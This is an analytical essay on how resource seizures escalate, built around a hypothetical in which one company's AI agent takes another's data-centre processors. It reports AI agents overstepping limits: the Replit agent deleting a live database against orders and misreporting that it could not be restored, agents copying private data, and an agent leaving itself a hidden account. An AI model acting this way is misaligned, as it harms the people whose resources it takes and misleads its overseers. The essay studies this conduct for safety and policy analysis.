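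Stolen money is easier to replace, because any dollar will do, provided the thief hasn't moved it out of reach. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by software on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The fund's rules held the ether in place for several weeks, which gave most of Ethereum's users time to agree to change the shared ledger so that investors could recover it. A minority refused on principle and split the network by keeping the old ledger, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

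Data is the hardest of these to give back, because whoever took it can return a file and keep a copy. Birch can change a stolen password but has no similar fix for a stolen trade secret, and Hugging Face had the same problem with the private data that OpenAI's agents copied.

A leader can back down from a public promise quickly, but doing so can be damaging, and the extent of the damage may not be clear when the leader makes the promise. Dutta (2011) gives the example of Anna Hazare, an Indian activist whose demands for an anti-corruption law conflicted with the government's. Unprecedented public support then made retreat very damaging for Hazare, and the government backed down. Announcing that a seizure is permanent can likewise make it too damaging for the taker to return something it could otherwise have returned easily.

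Who can undo a seizure matters as much as how easily it can be undone. If only Alder can release the processors, Birch has to persuade or force it to do so. If Birch can recover them without Alder's help, Alder gains little by seizing them first. Land mostly fits the second case, but recovering it is more violent, since a government can usually do so only by sending its own troops. States that seized territory often lost it again, but many of those losses came through war.

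### When undoing a clash makes clashes more common

Two agents dispute a resource worth 1. If neither claims it, each gets 0.5. If only one claims it, that agent gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.2. If both claim it, neither can withdraw, as in Baliga and Sjöström's game, and in this example the clash destroys the whole resource.

Let p be the probability that the other agent makes a claim. Claiming is worth 0.8(1 − p) on average, and holding back is worth 0.2p + 0.5(1 − p). These are equal at p = 0.6. If each agent claims with that probability, they clash 36% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.36 of the resource. (As in Ellingsen and Miettinen's game, there are also equilibria in which one agent always claims and the other always gives way.)

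Suppose the data centre can undo a clash, with a loss of 0.1 to each agent, and then split the resource equally. Each agent gets 0.4 from a clash and only 0.2 from giving way, so both always claim and every dispute ends in a clash. But the expected loss falls from 0.36 to 0.2, so judging the remedy by the number of clashes would wrongly suggest that it had failed.

The remedy is worth having only if it leaves each agent with a small loss. Suppose each agent loses r when a clash is undone. If r is at most 0.3, both always claim, and their combined loss is 2r. If r is higher, each claims with probability 0.3/r, and the expected combined loss is 0.18/r.

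| Cost to each agent of undoing a clash | Chance that each agent claims | Chance of a clash | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 0.20 |
| 0.18 | 100% | 100% | 0.36 |
| 0.30 | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 75% | 56% | 0.45 |
| 0.50 (nothing left to split) | 60% | 36% | 0.36 |

A remedy under which each agent loses 0.3 is worse than no remedy, because the agents clash every time and together lose more than half of the resource. Partial reversibility is therefore more dangerous than it looks. Backups that take a week to restore might encourage two companies to let their agents fight over a server, when they would have been more careful without backups.

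The result also depends on the data centre undoing only clashes. If it also reversed lone claims, and in every case deducted 0.1 from each agent that made a claim, an agent that claimed would get 0.4 whatever the other did, and one that held back would get 0.5. Neither would claim, and nothing would be lost. In a real dispute the data centre would have to work out who had claimed what, but this seems a better use of its effort than undoing clashes after they happen.

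### Waiting before an irreversible step

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that options are worth keeping, in a different setting from the one in which Schelling argued that having fewer can be useful. They studied whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much it will be worth undeveloped. People who wait can still develop the area later, but development can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefit of developing should be reduced to account for this loss of options, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year.

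Birch faces a choice of this kind on Monday morning. It could wipe Alder's systems at once, or wait a day to find out whether the seizure was deliberate. Let p be the chance that Alder has begun a deliberate campaign against it. Striking gains G if that is true and loses L if the seizure was a mistake. Waiting a day reduces the gain by k. Striking now is worth pG − (1 − p)L, and waiting is worth p(G − k), so Birch should wait if

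pk < (1 − p)L

With p = 0.5, G = 10, L = 6 and k = 2, striking now is worth 2 and waiting is worth 4. Someone who only checked whether striking was better than doing nothing would strike, and would get half the value of waiting. Birch should strike at once only if it would lose more than 6 by delaying a day, as it might if Alder's agent were about to lock Birch out of everything.

Suppose Birch could instead suspend Alder's account, and could undo a mistaken suspension at a loss of 1. With the other numbers unchanged, acting at once would be worth 4.5, slightly more than waiting. A target therefore has less reason to wait until it is sure when it can reverse its response.

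Arrow and Fisher's result depends on learning something by waiting. If Birch will know no more on Tuesday, waiting only delays it by a day. The result also concerns decisions made without an opponent who might back down in response to a commitment. When there is such an opponent, having fewer options can be better, but the advantage goes to a side that is seen to commit before the other does. An agent that can't tell whether anyone will see its commitment, or whether the other side has already made one, has more reason to follow Arrow and Fisher and keep its options open than to follow Schelling and commit.

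### Countermeasures that a state can take back

International law has a rule on reversibility for countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break a state's obligations but are permitted in response to another state's wrongful act. The rule appears in the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. Under Article 49, a state may take countermeasures only to get the other state to comply with its obligations, and should "as far as possible" choose measures that let it resume its own obligations afterwards. Under other articles, countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve the use of force and must stop once the other state complies.

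Freezing a government's bank account would normally satisfy the reversibility rule, but destroying its records would not. The words "as far as possible" leave room for exceptions. The articles are not a treaty, although courts and governments often treat much of them as a statement of existing law.

A dispute over the Danube tested these limits. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams, but Hungary abandoned its part in 1989. Czechoslovakia then built a different scheme on its own territory, and in October 1992 it diverted 80 to 90% of the river's water. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that both countries had acted unlawfully. It found that Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared resource unilaterally, and that the diversion was out of proportion to Hungary's breach. The Court said that a countermeasure must be reversible, but it didn't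 need to decide whether the diversion was.

This was a large seizure of something both countries needed, and it ended in a lawsuit instead of a war. The law was not the only reason, since both countries also wanted good relations with Western Europe. The case also shows that an unlawful seizure can last. The court told the two sides to negotiate, and the Slovak power station still runs on the diverted water.

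The articles cover what states owe each other, so they give a company like Birch no right to take countermeasures. Birch could still follow the same principle by saving Alder's unfinished results before it clears the block. Alder would then be delayed but would keep its three days of work, and it would have less reason to treat Birch's response as an escalation.

### Training agents to avoid irreversible effects

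Researchers have tried to build a similar caution into AI agents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues used the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because going around it would be slower. Designers can't list in advance everything the robot should avoid damaging, so the aim is a general penalty for side effects.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty called relative reachability in 2018. It compares the situations the agent could still reach after acting with those it could have reached if it had done nothing. Breaking a vase lowers the score because no action can restore it. Moving a chair hardly matters, since the agent can move it back.

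Choosing what to compare the world with turned out to be difficult. If the agent compares the world with how it was at the start, it has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. Alder's agent might even prevent Birch from starting its job. If the agent compares the world with one in which it did nothing, it may finish its task and then undo the benefits to get back to that world. Krakovna and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing each step with doing nothing at that step.

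Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed another measure, attainable utility preservation, which is especially relevant to seizures. The agent gets a set of extra goals that it isn't supposed to pursue. For an action a in situation s, its penalty is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could achieve goal i from then on, and ∅ means doing nothing. Because the formula takes the absolute value, the agent loses points for becoming more able to achieve these goals as well as for becoming less able. Taking two thousand processors would make Alder's agent better at many things, so it would count as a large side effect even if the agent could return them all. Relative reachability penalises only lost possibilities, and might not penalise this seizure at all.

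Both measures are based on what the agent could do, not what Birch could do, so the penalty might be small if the agent took a resource that was vital to Birch but of little use for the agent's own extra goals. Somebody also has to decide how heavily to weigh the penalty, and the agent will ignore it if the weight is too low or do nothing if the weight is too high.

Turner and colleagues later tested their method in a larger game, where it avoided many side effects while still completing the tasks. But published tests of these penalties have mostly used small simulated worlds in which the agent's options are easy to calculate. Nobody can list all the situations an agent with internet access might reach, and developers of language-model agents seem to rely mainly on simpler precautions: limiting what an agent can use, keeping backups, and training it to ask before taking an important step.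 OpenAI reported in January 2025 that its web-browsing agent Operator asked for confirmation in about 92% of the cases where it should have. At that rate, an agent that takes 50 such steps would skip about four confirmations.

An agent can also be wrong about what it can undo. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. A target that is wrongly told it cannot recover what an agent seized may retaliate as if the loss were permanent.

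Asking for confirmation mainly protects the agent's own principal. If Alder's agent had asked whether to extend its session, a tired manager might well have agreed without knowing that the processors were reserved for Birch from Monday. To protect Birch, the agent would have had to check the booking or ask Birch.

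## Uncertain blame, and the record of computer intrusions

Before Birch can complain or retaliate, it has to find out whose agent took its processors. Even if Birch traces the session to Alder, it may not know whether anyone there wanted the session extended. A target unsure of either point may hold back and let the taker escape, or retaliate against somebody who took nothing.

### Mistakes in assigning blame

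*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) studies a target that can miss an attack, perceive one that never happened (a false alarm), or blame the wrong attacker.

All three have occurred. While the Stuxnet worm was damaging Iran's centrifuges at Natanz, the Iranians spent more than a year suspecting faulty parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage by their own people. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee warned the FBI of an apparent Russian intrusion that turned out to be a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch. In 1998, when the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, somebody broke into American military networks through Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. A team sent to Abu Dhabi found only a room full of servers. The intruders were two sixteen-year-olds in California and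 an eighteen-year-old Israeli.

In the model, the target sees some evidence and works out how likely it is that suspect i is guilty:

βᵢ = aᵢπᵢ / (a₀π₀ + a₁π₁ + … + aₙπₙ)

Here aᵢ is the probability that suspect i attacked, before anyone looks at the evidence, and a₀ is the probability that nobody did. Each π is the probability of seeing this evidence in the corresponding case. The target gains y by retaliating against the right attacker and loses 1 − y by retaliating against the wrong one, so it retaliates only if βᵢ > 1 − y.

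Suppose a wrongful reprisal would hurt Birch three times as much as a correct one would help it. Then y is 0.25, and Birch must be more than 75% sure. The only suspects are Alder and a third company, Cedar. On any weekend, each has a one-in-three chance of being the one able to seize Birch's processors. Given the chance, Alder takes them 80% of the time and Cedar 50%, and otherwise they hold back for fear of retaliation. Birch overlooks a third of all seizures. When it notices one by Alder, the evidence always points to Alder, but when it notices one by Cedar, the evidence is equally likely to point to either company. (These probabilities come from an example by Baliga and colleagues.)

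If the evidence points to Alder, the chance that Alder is guilty is

(0.8 × ⅔) / (0.8 × ⅔ + 0.5 × ⅓) ≈ 0.76

This is just enough for Birch to retaliate. If the evidence points to Cedar, Birch can be certain that Cedar did it. Even so, about one in five of Birch's reprisals hits Alder for something Cedar did.

Now suppose Cedar starts taking the processors at every opportunity. Evidence against Alder then means only a 62% chance that Alder is guilty, so Birch stops retaliating against it. Alder notices this and starts taking them at every opportunity too. That raises the chance to only 67%, so Birch still does nothing. Baliga and colleagues prove that, in general, when one suspect becomes more aggressive, the others look less guilty and so become bolder. But suspicion is relative, so if all the suspects attack twice as often, each looks at least as guilty as before.

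### When better evidence makes things worse

Birch might respond by buying better monitoring. Suppose the new system detects every seizure by Alder, but the ones Birch used to miss look like Cedar's work. Evidence against Cedar, which used to be conclusive, now means only a 38% chance that Cedar is guilty. Birch stops acting on it, so Cedar faces no consequences and takes the processors whenever it can. Evidence against Alder then becomes too weak to act on as well, and Alder also takes the processors whenever it can.

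Seizures rise from 43% of weekends to 67%, while reprisals fall from 29% to none. Someone who counted only reprisals would wrongly conclude that the monitoring had ended the conflict. Uncertain blame can therefore make each seizure less likely to escalate while making seizures more common.

Other improvements, such as reducing false alarms or detecting more attacks in a way that also identifies the attacker, always strengthen deterrence in the model. But waiting for near-certainty can weaken it. If Birch sometimes gets perfect evidence, it has more reason to doubt imperfect evidence, and a taker can exploit that doubt.

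Having a milder way to retaliate can also weaken deterrence, because the victim of an attack may use it instead of a harsher response that attackers would fear more. The reversible suspension that looked attractive when Birch was deciding whether to wait has this drawback. Suspending Alder's account does less harm if Alder is innocent, but the prospect of it also gives Alder less to fear. For a company that will go on sharing a data centre with Alder, avoiding a wrongful reprisal probably matters more than deterrence.

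Baliga and colleagues find that a target deters attacks better if it can commit to retaliating. In their analysis, the target should rely on the most informative evidence and may do well to retaliate less than before when the evidence is weak. They leave open what happens when an innocent suspect hits back. If Birch punishes Alder for Cedar's seizure, Alder sees an unprovoked attack, and the dispute now involves all three.

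### "We did not order this"

Birch can be certain whose AI agent took the processors and still be unsure whether the principal intended it. Suppose that of every 100 seizures by agents, 70 are accidents and 30 are deliberate, and that the principal always denies ordering them. If Birch wants to punish only deliberate seizures and still needs to be more than 75% sure, the 30% chance that a seizure was deliberate is too low. Birch accepts the denial, which is usually true, and does not retaliate.

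Accepting the excuse also protects the 30 companies that are lying. Once other companies see that the excuse works, more of them may order seizures and blame their agents. If accidents stay at 70, Birch will keep accepting the excuse until deliberate seizures rise from 30 to 210, bringing the total from 100 to 280. After that, Birch will retaliate despite the denials, and up to a quarter of its reprisals will hit companies that are telling the truth.

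If developers made agents more reliable, so that there were only 10 accidents, the excuse would stop working once there were 30 deliberate seizures. More reliable agents would therefore make it harder to pass off a deliberate seizure as an accident, much as fewer false alarms strengthen deterrence in the model.

Governments have used similar excuses. Russia at first denied that the soldiers without insignia in Crimea were its own. Pakistan said the intruders at Kargil were Kashmiri militants, but India published a recording of two Pakistani generals discussing the operation by phone. By then Indian forces were already fighting to retake the posts, so the denial had done little to calm India.

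A dishonest principal can also deny ordering a seizure, so an honest one needs to support its denial by doing something a dishonest one would avoid. It can return the resource, pay for the damage and let the target inspect the agent's instructions. OpenAI's shutdown of the model behind the Hugging Face attack made its account easier to believe. But the instructions don't always show how far the principal is to blame. A manager who knows how such agents behave might tell one to do whatever it takes to finish by Monday, without ordering a seizure or trying to prevent one.

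The company that supplies the model may have the best evidence of who is to blame for an attack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work of attacking about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. Unlike the victims, Anthropic could see what people had told the model to do.

Some takers may try to make their agents look like someone else's. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. In Baliga and colleagues' model, the suspects most worth imitating are those that attack often and are easy to recognise. A company whose agents are notorious for breaking into computer systems would therefore be ideal to imitate. This notoriety might also help the company, because it could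 blame its own deliberate seizures on an imitator.

Clarke and Knake proposed in 2010 that governments should be held responsible for any cyberattack from their territory, whoever carried it out, which would avoid arguments about intent. Baliga and colleagues object that this would lead to more retaliation on weak evidence, since an attacker can route an attack through almost any country. A similar rule making principals pay for whatever their AI agents took seems easier to defend, because a mistaken demand for money does less harm than a mistaken reprisal and a court can correct it.

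### When the loss is only a machine

A target's response also depends on what it lost, and seizures by AI agents rarely put anyone's life at risk. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether the presence of a crew could explain such a difference.

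He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team had half an hour to plan a response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams learned that they had lost a Predator drone, and three learned that they had lost a crewed plane and the four people in it. The scenario was otherwise the same.

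None of the drone teams proposed a military strike, and all three of the other teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams proposing strikes would be exactly these three is 1 in 35.

The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force. One officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Players who had lost a drone joked about it, while those who had lost a crew spoke of duty and risked further fighting to recover the bodies. But the drone teams worried about looking weak, and one of them threatened to use force if Katunia did it again. Lin-Greenberg expects this restraint to weaken if losses accumulate.

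In the games, the crewed aircraft cost more than the drone and its loss killed four people, so the effects of price and deaths were hard to separate. Lin-Greenberg's survey of 158 American officers separates them better. On average, the officers favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. Money also seems to matter less than lives. After Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been in it, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

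Nobody played Katunia, so the games can't show whether a second or third round would have been more violent. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a drone if they expect little retaliation. Incidents may therefore escalate less but happen more often, as with uncertain blame. According to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he later wrote that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning that they give states more ways to hurt each other without killing people.

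RAND's wargame with thinking machines, in which speed led to unintended escalation, doesn't contradict this, because Lin-Greenberg's players had time to talk and people were flying the drones. If Birch's staff are deciding what to do about some lost processors, they are in much the same position as the drone teams. They would probably show less restraint if Alder's agent had taken the processors from a hospital and a patient had died.

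### Seizing access to computers

Computer intrusions are the closest precedent for an agent that seizes access. Fischerkeller argues that states in this field rarely make threats and mostly act by fait accompli. One of his examples is China's theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management. China made no demand before taking the records, and the United States did not escalate.

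He argues that a government can discourage land seizures by stating more clearly what it will defend, but that computer intruders look for flaws in software, and there are always more of those. After a flaw known as EternalBlue became public in April 2017, attackers used it within seven months to extort money, destroy data, rob bank customers and mine cryptocurrency, and no government could have announced in advance a limit that covered all four uses.

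Repeated intrusions can also add up to a large gain, whereas a strip of land is usually a small one. The intrusions resemble the slices in Fearon's model, each too small to fight over. Fischerkeller concludes that the United States should keep looking for flaws and either fix them or exploit them before its rivals do.

He uses the term a little loosely. According to a 2013 report he cites, Chinese operators who stole intellectual property kept their access for 356 days on average. For most of that time they were betting that nobody would notice, not that the victim would give way. The theft of the personnel records fits the definition better, because the American government found out and still held back.

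### How often states have hit back

The political scientists Valeriano and Maness, in *Avoiding Escalation in Cyberspace*, report that 78% of the cyber actions between states in their data drew no counterstrike. Seventeen actions, or 15%, drew a cyber response, and only two of those responses were more severe than the original action. Another seven drew a conventional response. If we also count those seven as escalation, because they took the dispute beyond computers, about nine of 110 actions, or 8%, led to escalation.

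A 2019 Cato Institute paper by Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen covers a larger set of 272 operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Of these, 89 (33%) drew a cyber response within a year. Most responses were minor, such as defacing a website, and few were more severe than the original operation. Of the 35 that were more than minor, 25 were part of American efforts to counter repeated Russian and Chinese intrusions, so the figures for stronger responses mostly describe one country.

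The one-year window may inflate the rate of response, because two rivals that hack each other several times a year will appear to be responding even if each would have carried out the same operations anyway. On the other hand, the 33% leaves out sanctions, criminal charges and military responses.

Valeriano and Jensen suggest that cyber operations can replace riskier military ones. They cite the attacks that overloaded Turkish bank and government websites after Turkey shot down the Russian jet, which they say were better than Russian missiles hitting Turkish bases. But Russia also bombed Turkish-backed rebels after the shootdown, so the cyberattacks were at most a partial substitute for force.

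In both counts, the rate of serious escalation is far below the 36% of initial land grabs that became wars. War on the Rocks gives several reasons why states may hold back. They may be unable to identify the attacker quickly or confidently enough, they lose the advantage of a secret capability once they reveal it, and the damage is usually smaller than in a physical attack.

### What the public would support

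Voters may also put less pressure on governments to retaliate after a cyberattack. *Responding to Uncertainty* reports that Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in 2019 that Americans were less willing to support retaliation after a cyberattack than after a physical attack with the same effects. Slides by Schneider, published by NSI (2018), describe a survey experiment that measured support for air strikes in response to an attack on an American power station. Its nine versions combined each method of attack (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with each kind of harm (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout). Such a design can show whether people care about the method as well as the damage.

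It is less clear why the method should matter. *Responding to Uncertainty* argues that an attack's covertness matters most, meaning how certain the blame is and how soon it becomes known. People who read about a cyberattack may assume that nobody can be sure who did it.

*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) assumes, much as Baliga and colleagues do, that voters want a minimum level of certainty before they support a diplomatic, economic or military response. According to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), participants in a typical question might compare an attack that intelligence sources were 70% sure came from China with one they were 40% sure came from Britain. Their answers depend on the level of certainty, but may also depend on whether the suspect is a rival or an ally.

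Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans supported retaliation in kind and were willing to go further as casualties and economic damage rose. They also wanted harsher responses to state agencies and terrorist groups than to individuals or civilian hackers. An AI agent acting without orders might get the milder response, but only if people believed that nobody had sent it. These findings are a better guide to the pressure on governments than to the behaviour of a company like Birch, which doesn't answer to voters.

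### What the record may leave out

States often retaliate in secret. Valeriano and Jensen write that for every operation we know about, there are surely countless others that we don't. If outsiders had noticed only half of the responses in their data, the true response rate would be about 65% instead of 33%. Undiscovered intrusions would lower the rate, as unnoticed land grabs do. Hidden responses are likely to be fairly mild, since it is hard to conceal an air strike or a long blackout, so they affect estimates of how often states respond more than estimates of how often a seizure leads to war.

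The small number of destructive attacks is a more serious problem. In an expanded version of the data that the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes, 61% of 433 incidents were espionage and 28% were simple disruptions. Only about 15% of the 272 earlier operations, or 40, were attempts to damage or destroy a system. According to War on the Rocks, cyber conflict has not yet escalated into conventional war. But if none of these 40 attacks led to war, the risk of war per attack could still be as high as 7%, at the usual 95% confidence limit.

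A recent case shows both the difficulty of assigning blame and the restraint of the country attacked. In December 2025, hackers attacked more than thirty Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats nearly half a million customers, but failed to cut off power or heat. The security company ESET linked the attack to a group within Russian military intelligence, while Poland's response team linked it to hackers associated with a different Russian service, the FSB. Poland blamed Russia and did not respond with force, though it would probably have been under much more pressure to do so if people had frozen to death.

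Calm periods may also be a poor guide to crises. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues for asking how cyber capabilities cause escalation under particular geopolitical conditions. It describes several mechanisms, including ones in which cyber capabilities relieve tensions or set off a conflict. Most of the behaviour that Fischerkeller describes took place between states not already in a military crisis.

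Policy has changed since 2016, when most of these data end. In 2018 the United States gave its military more freedom to act inside other countries' networks. Fischerkeller welcomes this, while Valeriano and Jensen fear that rivals will mistake it for preparation to attack. Companies may be getting bolder too. Google said in August 2025 that it was setting up a unit to disrupt hackers' operations by legal means.

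Even with complete records, researchers would disagree about what counts as escalation. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) points out that researchers rarely measure escalation by transparent rules, and often count incidents or rate their severity instead. A rise in recorded intrusions can mean that a conflict is getting worse, or only that detection has improved.

### Access kept for later

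Some intruders gain access to systems without taking anything at first. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had entered communications, energy, transport and water systems, in some cases at least five years earlier, and were preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. The United States removed the group's software from hundreds of hijacked routers, which was closer to taking back control than to escalation. This looks like a fairly quiet episode in a count of responses, but the original intrusion would have been part of a much larger conflict if the hackers kept some of their access and used it in a war over Taiwan.

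Such access can also support a threat. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting and had linked them to American support for Taiwan. A threat works only if the other side knows about it, but once the Americans knew about the access, they could look for the intruders and remove them. Secret access is more useful in an attack. When American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, much of Caracas lost power. President Trump credited "a certain expertise that we have", and The New York Times later reported that a cyberattack had caused the outage.

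A target that finds an intruder may be unable to tell spying from preparation for an attack, because both begin with gaining access and staying hidden. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* warns that a nuclear-armed state could mistake espionage for an attack on its nuclear deterrent. Malicious software could also spread by accident from ordinary military systems to nuclear ones. Either could persuade a government that it must use its nuclear weapons before it loses them. An intrusion into such a system by an AI agent would look just as threatening, even if nobody had ordered it.

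Alder's agent could create the same doubt on a small scale by leaving itself an extra account to make extending its session easier next time. Birch would lose nothing until someone used the account. But if Birch found the account during a quarrel with Alder, it might reasonably suspect that Alder was preparing sabotage and immediately lock Alder out of everything. Alder could prevent this by keeping a record of every account its agent opened and telling Birch about them.

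## When being first prevents a fight

A secret account can start a quarrel between Alder and Birch, but holding a resource openly often prevents one. People rarely fight over a train seat that somebody is already sitting in, even if they want it just as much. If latecomers always let the first arrival keep a resource, taking it first settles the dispute. Biologists and economists have worked out when latecomers should give way, and some evidence comes from laboratories, goldfields and markets.

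### Hawks, doves and holders

The biologist John Maynard Smith and his colleagues developed the hawk–dove game in the 1970s to explain why animals often settle disputes without serious injury. Two animals compete for a resource worth 4. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and a dove retreats if the other fights. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the resource or suffer an injury valued at −10, so the expected value for each is (4 − 10)/2 = −3. Two doves share the resource.

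| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Playing hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Playing dove | 0 | 2 |

Hawks and doves each do better than the other when they are rare. The two strategies balance when animals play hawk 40% of the time, since each is then worth an average of 1.2. Two hawks then meet and fight in 0.4², or 16%, of encounters.

When one animal gets there first and both follow Maynard Smith's rule, "fight if you hold it, yield if you do not", they don't fight. If each animal is equally likely to be the holder, each can expect 2 instead of 1.2. Neither gains by breaking the rule, because among animals that follow it, one that always fights can expect 0.5, and one that always yields can expect 1.

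Being first matters only because it gives both sides the same way to tell who should yield, so the holder doesn't have to be stronger. In theory the reverse rule, under which the holder yields to the newcomer, would prevent fights just as well. But *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti, 2021) cites a survey of 100 papers on animal contests in which 84 species followed the ordinary rule and only one followed the reverse. One explanation is that under the reverse rule no animal could keep anything long enough to benefit from it. Another is that holders have more to lose. An animal that has learned where to feed in its territory would have to start again elsewhere, and people tend to value a thing more once they have it.

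### What the rule needs

The rule prevents fights only if an injury does more harm than the prize is worth. If the loss from injury is 3 instead of 10, a newcomer that fights a hawk gains 0.5 on average, while one that yields gets nothing. Newcomers therefore stop following the rule and fight.

Both sides must also see who was first. Suppose the true holder always knows that it was first, but the newcomer wrongly believes the same in a fraction m of encounters, and each of these becomes a fight. An animal that believes it was first then has a 2m/(1 + m) chance of facing an opponent that fights. With the original injury cost of 10, standing firm is worthwhile only if this chance is below 40%, which means m must be below 25%. But once m exceeds 16%, fights are more common than they would be without any rule. So when m is between 16% and 25%, each side has good reason to follow the rule, even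 though it leaves both worse off.

The rule is also fragile if the same parties always arrive late. Fabbri and colleagues mention the "desperado effect", described by the biologist Alan Grafen, in which those who always lose under the rule eventually have no reason to respect it. A newcomer may also challenge a clear first holder if it fears that the resource will make the holder too strong to resist later.

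### Possession in the laboratory

People seem to adopt the rule when they need it. In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson (2011) had participants control figures in a virtual world, where they could gather food worth real money and fight over it. When the experimenters placed the food in patches, whoever arrived first was more likely to win. When they spread it evenly, costly fights were rare and they found no such convention.

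This suggests that agents are more likely to respect possession of a large block of processors than of spare capacity they can find elsewhere. But the first arrival in the patchy world was only more likely to win, not certain to.

Fabbri and colleagues tested whether possession is special in preventing fights or whether any visible difference between players works as well. In groups of six, 474 people, mostly students, played 30 rounds of a hawk–dove game, with partners randomly reassigned within the group each round. The prize was 50 tokens. Two hawks lost 25 each on average, and two doves got only 15 each because sharing was costly. In theory, players who ignored the difference between them would play hawk about 58% of the time, and a third of meetings would become fights.

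In three versions, one player already held the tokens when the game began. The player had been given them at random by the computer, had won them in a treasure hunt, or had earned them by doing better at a dull task with sliders on a screen. In two other versions, nobody held the tokens, and the players were assigned red or blue, either at random or through a treasure hunt.

Holders fought more often than newcomers in all three versions with possession, and the reverse rule never emerged. Colours produced a clear convention when players had won them in the treasure hunt but not when they were random, although in theory random colours should have worked as well as possession. So people look for a difference that seems to justify the outcome, and possession provides one even when it comes from luck.

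Fabbri and colleagues found the most coordination when players had earned their possession, but earning it probably also led to slightly more fights. Players who had earned the tokens were more likely to fight for them, and less likely to back down, than players who had received them as a gift, while newcomers yielded at about the same rate in both cases. A company that has put months of work into a resource may likewise defend it harder without its rival becoming any more willing to yield.

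### Claims in the California gold rush

In January 1848 James Marshall found gold at a sawmill he was building for the rancher John Sutter. Within weeks the American military governor, Colonel Richard Mason, abolished Mexican mining law in California and put nothing in its place. Many of his soldiers then deserted to dig for gold. Umbeck (1977), in *The California Gold Rush*, used this period to study what people do about a valuable resource when no government assigns it.

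Nearly every miner carried a gun in 1848, but there was little reported violence. In six months, the known goldfields grew from a small area around the mill to more than 10,000 square miles, so it was usually easier to move on than to fight. Umbeck found no agreement from that year giving one person the exclusive right to a piece of land. The goldfields were much like the evenly spread food in DeScioli and Wilson's experiment.

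By the end of 1849 California had about 107,000 people, and miners were getting in each other's way. They began to hold meetings and vote on rules. A miner could typically hold one claim of a fixed size, marked with stakes, and the others would help him defend it as long as he kept working it. One miner posted a notice that his claim was "backed up by shotgun amendments". Umbeck collected nearly 200 of these agreements, all decided by majority vote. Miners therefore formally agreed to respect possession when good land became scarce, at a time when a fight could easily be fatal and stakes showed who had been there first.

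However, being first did not give a miner full ownership. *Gold Rushes Are All the Same* (McDowell, 2012) describes the earliest claims as barely more than rights of use. *Gold Rush Legacy* (Clay and Wright, 2012) examines 52 codes from 1850 to 1852. All of them limited the size of claims, and 42 required the holder to work the land. Tools left in a hole meant that the miner was coming back. If he stayed away too long without a good reason, someone else could lawfully "jump" the claim, which was the most common way to get one. The miners' rule for when to fight therefore depended more on who was using a claim than on who got there first.

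In an earlier paper, *Order Without Law*, Clay and Wright argue that the codes gave as much attention to jumpers as to holders, which led to chronic insecurity and litigation. This corrects Umbeck's account of secure property, but it doesn't show that the rules failed to prevent violence, because miners who sue each other are in a conflict that hasn't escalated to shooting.

The work requirement may have helped keep the peace. Most claims turned out to be poor, so a miner who held one would probably be looking for another soon. Clay and Wright report McDowell's suggestion that miners could imagine jumping a claim as easily as holding one. A rule that let newcomers take idle land gave them a reason to respect land that others were using, which made them less likely to become desperadoes.

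Respect for possession broke down when newcomers were too numerous or the holder too weak. In one district, the first arrivals had taken generous claims along a river, and a much larger crowd then voted to cut every claim to forty feet. The holders could not stop this, but the crowd still let people choose the new claims in order of arrival. Sutter and Marshall fared worse. They asked miners near the mill for up to half of their gold, later reduced this to a third, and gave up after a party from Oregon refused to pay.

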